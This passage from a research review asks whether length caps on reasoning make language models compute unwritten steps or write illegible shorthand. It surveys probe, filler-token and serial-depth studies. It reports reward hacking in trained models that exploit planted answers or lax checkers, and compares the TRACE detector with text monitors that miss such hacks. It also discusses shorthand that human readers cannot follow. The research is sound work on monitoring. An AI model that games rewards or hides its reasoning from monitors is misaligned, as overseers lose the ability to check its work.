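They then trained models on shortened rollouts, with a bonus for short correct answers. On a set of olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 4.6% and its output shrank by 46.3%. These two figures do not show whether the model still computes the steps it stopped writing.

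An answer that settles early has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different control:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or remembered problem | Keep none of the reasoning | The model is already right |
| Redundant text | Search the kept text for the answer | The answer appears before the cut |
| Shortcut | Replace the suspected clue with a false one | The answer changes with the clue |
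| Unwritten computation | Find intermediate values in the activations and alter them | The answer changes, although the text never gave those values |

The explanations overlap. A model that solves an easy problem immediately has computed the solution in its activations, but it may have been able to do this before training under a cap.

### Checking whether the answer is already in the text

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, also searched the kept text for a written answer. At each cut, they multiplied accuracy by the share of correct answers that had not yet appeared in that text. If a model solves 60% of problems at some cut and has already written the answer to a third of those, the result is 0.4. They averaged these results over all cuts to get a latent reasoning score.

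The table shows their results in English for three distilled DeepSeek models.

| Model size | Grade-school problems: average accuracy over cuts | Grade-school problems: latent score | AIME: average accuracy over cuts | AIME: latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 14B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 32B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The models often had the right answer to grade-school problems before they wrote it, but rarely did on AIME. The score for having the answer early also depends on language. The 7B model scored only 0.08 on the same grade-school problems in Swahili, so easy arithmetic was not enough for an early answer.

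The score can overstate unwritten work because it only checks whether the final answer appears in the kept text. If that text gives 24 eggs at $3 each, the model has only one multiplication left, yet a correct answer still counts as latent. Cuts near the start of the reasoning are more informative. In English and several other widely used languages, the models solved about 20% of the grade-school problems with no written reasoning.

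In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) took three measurements at each stage of a model's reasoning. They forced the model to answer, used a trained classifier called a probe to predict its final answer from its activations, and, as a control, asked another language model whether the text had indicated an answer yet. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, where most questions need recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which needs more reasoning.

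On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up later. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

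A cap could therefore remove most of the text on recall questions without moving any computation into the activations, because the model had the answer before it wrote the text. Larger models had the answer earlier. In the smallest distilled model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

### Using early rewards to detect shortcuts

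*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applies the early-answer test to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Its method, TRACE, plots the expected reward against the share of reasoning kept and uses the area under the curve as a score. A model that can earn the full reward after 10% of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that needs 90% scores about 0.1. A shortcut usually takes less work than the real task, so it should produce a high score.

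The researchers trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. For mathematics, they sampled five forced answers at each point where they cut off the reasoning, then averaged the rewards. They flagged a response if its score exceeded the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

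To find out which responses depended on a planted answer, researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. This control distinguishes responses that relied on the planted answer from those where the problem was easy enough for the model to solve without it.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with text monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They measured both by F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With a 3-billion-parameter model and planted answers in all the training problems, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor below 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a planted answer, TRACE still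 scored above 0.8.

Another experiment made the clue harder to use, for example by writing 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn the shortcut, and the largest text monitor could detect the more complex versions but missed the direct one. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models had to write out a shortcut when it required computation.

TRACE has not been used to test caps, and its use of percentages would make scores hard to compare across them. Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens but could answer after 1,000, for a score of about 0.75. If it learns under a cap to stop at 1,250 tokens and still needs the first 1,000, its score falls to 0.2, even though it needs the same amount of text. A comparison across caps should therefore plot reward against the number of tokens. If the capped model needed only 300 tokens, it might have found a shorter written method, a shortcut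 or a way to compute more without writing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also warn that overthinking raises the score, and suggest calibrating the score on problems without loopholes.

### Why hard problems need text

The limit Korbak and colleagues describe applies to each forward pass, the single run through a Transformer's layers that produces one token. If a chain of dependent steps is too long for one pass, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text it generates.

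*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations a network can perform between one readable point and the next. Multiplying two numbers adds one step. Summing four numbers adds two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

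For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, T tokens, they calculated these upper bounds:

| Model | Formula | Upper bound on serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 20 steps to the larger model's bound, because the extra positions mostly let the network do more work in parallel. Each step is an elementary arithmetic operation inside the network, so 11,662 of them may amount to only a few steps of reasoning.

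A cap does not change the architecture, so it cannot raise this bound. It could only train the model to use more of its existing depth. But a capped model may still leave important steps unwritten despite the bound. A model with a 4,000-token cap has up to 4,000 forward passes, and each step it leaves out may be short enough for one pass.

The calculation assumes that written tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing this by asking questions about the model's reasoning, and caution that a large increase in reasoning training could weaken the assumption. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) instead proposes a standard that developers can apply before training, based on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not stop a token from counting as readable under that standard, so the measure would not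 change if training made the text harder to follow.

### What models solve without written reasoning

A model asked for only the final answer may still write out its working. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore uses two baselines for 29 open models. The first asks the model to answer without working. The second supplies the opening of the answer and allows the model at most 16 more tokens. A study of capped models would need the second baseline, since a model could otherwise move its reasoning into the answer.

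*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) examines models that make a decision in one forward pass. It sorts 738 items from real tasks by how much thinking a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model needed to answer them. One-pass models did almost as well as they could on items that needed no thinking. On items that needed thinking, one-pass models with 27 billion parameters got 62–70% right, and those with 4 or 9 billion got 53–60%.

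The study also built one-pass models on top of reasoning models, but this made almost no difference. The two 4-billion-parameter versions scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and both 9-billion-parameter versions scored 90.1%. Learning to reason in text had not made these models better at answering without it. The comparison did not involve length pressure, which might have a different effect.

### Computing over meaningless tokens

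Researchers have also placed filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which gives models extra positions to compute in without letting them write anything useful. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's reasoning with dots gave no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small Transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training on problems that split into parallel parts. Training on reasoning whose steps depended on the particular problem did not carry over to filler, and accuracy with filler stayed at the baseline on their longer problems.

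Some recent models benefit without such training. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, showing each model ten solved examples first. The table gives percent accuracy with and without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler for four models that the researchers could force to answer immediately.

| Model | Nested arithmetic: no filler | Nested arithmetic: filler | Four-digit multiplication: no filler | Four-digit multiplication: filler |
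|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The columns without filler show how much models can do in their activations alone. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% and 98.5% on the two tasks, but this measurement is less certain because its service does not allow a forced opening. The gains from filler are harder to interpret. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, a gain remained even when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so extra computation on the question cannot have caused it.

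*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports stronger evidence of computation, drawn from the activations of two open models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. An automated method recovered the intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions in 82–94% of cases across four kinds of task. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two factual values correctly, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its activations often contained both numbers but not their sum.

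Brauer and colleagues also copied the activations at the filler positions from one problem into another. In problems that added a number to a single fact, this moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The values at those positions therefore affected the output. As the limit on serial steps would suggest, their order resembled the model's usual single pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation.

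These experiments show that models can do computation without writing out the steps, but a generation cap does not particularly favor using filler for it, because a dot counts as much toward the limit as a word. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the ability in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

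Their length-penalty experiment also found no evidence of hidden computation. The model wrote reasoning for two questions and was rewarded for answering the second correctly while keeping that question's reasoning to a small share of the total text. It could have worked on the second question while writing about the first, but it padded its reasoning about the first question instead, which reduced the second question's share. Removing the padding did not lower accuracy on the second question, while removing the second question's own reasoning did. A cap on total length would not reward padding, so a model might respond differently to a cap.

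### Shorthand that a reader cannot follow

Length pressure could also leave the work in the text but make it unreadable. Such shorthand differs from unwritten computation because the model still depends on the words, which can be tested by deleting them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models considerably reduced their performance.

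In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress documents using symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. In one result, the compressed text was 27.9% of the original length and kept 99.5% of the meaning by their measure. People answered questions about the compressed passages less accurately than about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. Other models could often read the text too, so a monitoring model might understand shorthand that a person cannot. But the researchers asked for this style and applied it to documents, so their results do not show that a cap produces it in reasoning.

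Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow. They proved that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary language, though this does not mean it will. They then trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times with RLVR and five times by imitating worked solutions. Other models read growing portions of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer.

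RLVR made the reasoning less legible than imitation did for Llama and Gemma, by 0.24 and 0.17 on a measure of the area between the two curves. For Qwen the difference was only 0.02, in the other direction. The gaps remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new, since Qwen could already solve many of the problems. All the RLVR runs had the same 256-token limit, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing it.

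*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can be coherent from line to line but still skip a critical step that only a strong model can fill in. The model that wrote the reasoning may have computed the skipped step in its activations, or it may have guessed.

The closest evidence from training under length pressure comes from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who also used language models as readers. In the prediction test, the readers could still use Qwen3-8B's reasoning after the Kimi penalty had cut it by 65%, but it misled them when a changed detail in the question reversed the answer. Seeing the reasoning lowered their accuracy in those cases by 2 to 3 points before training, and length pressure lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. In one example from before training, Olmo3-7B dismissed a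 patient's genetic risk in its reasoning, but changed its diagnosis when that risk rose from low to medium.
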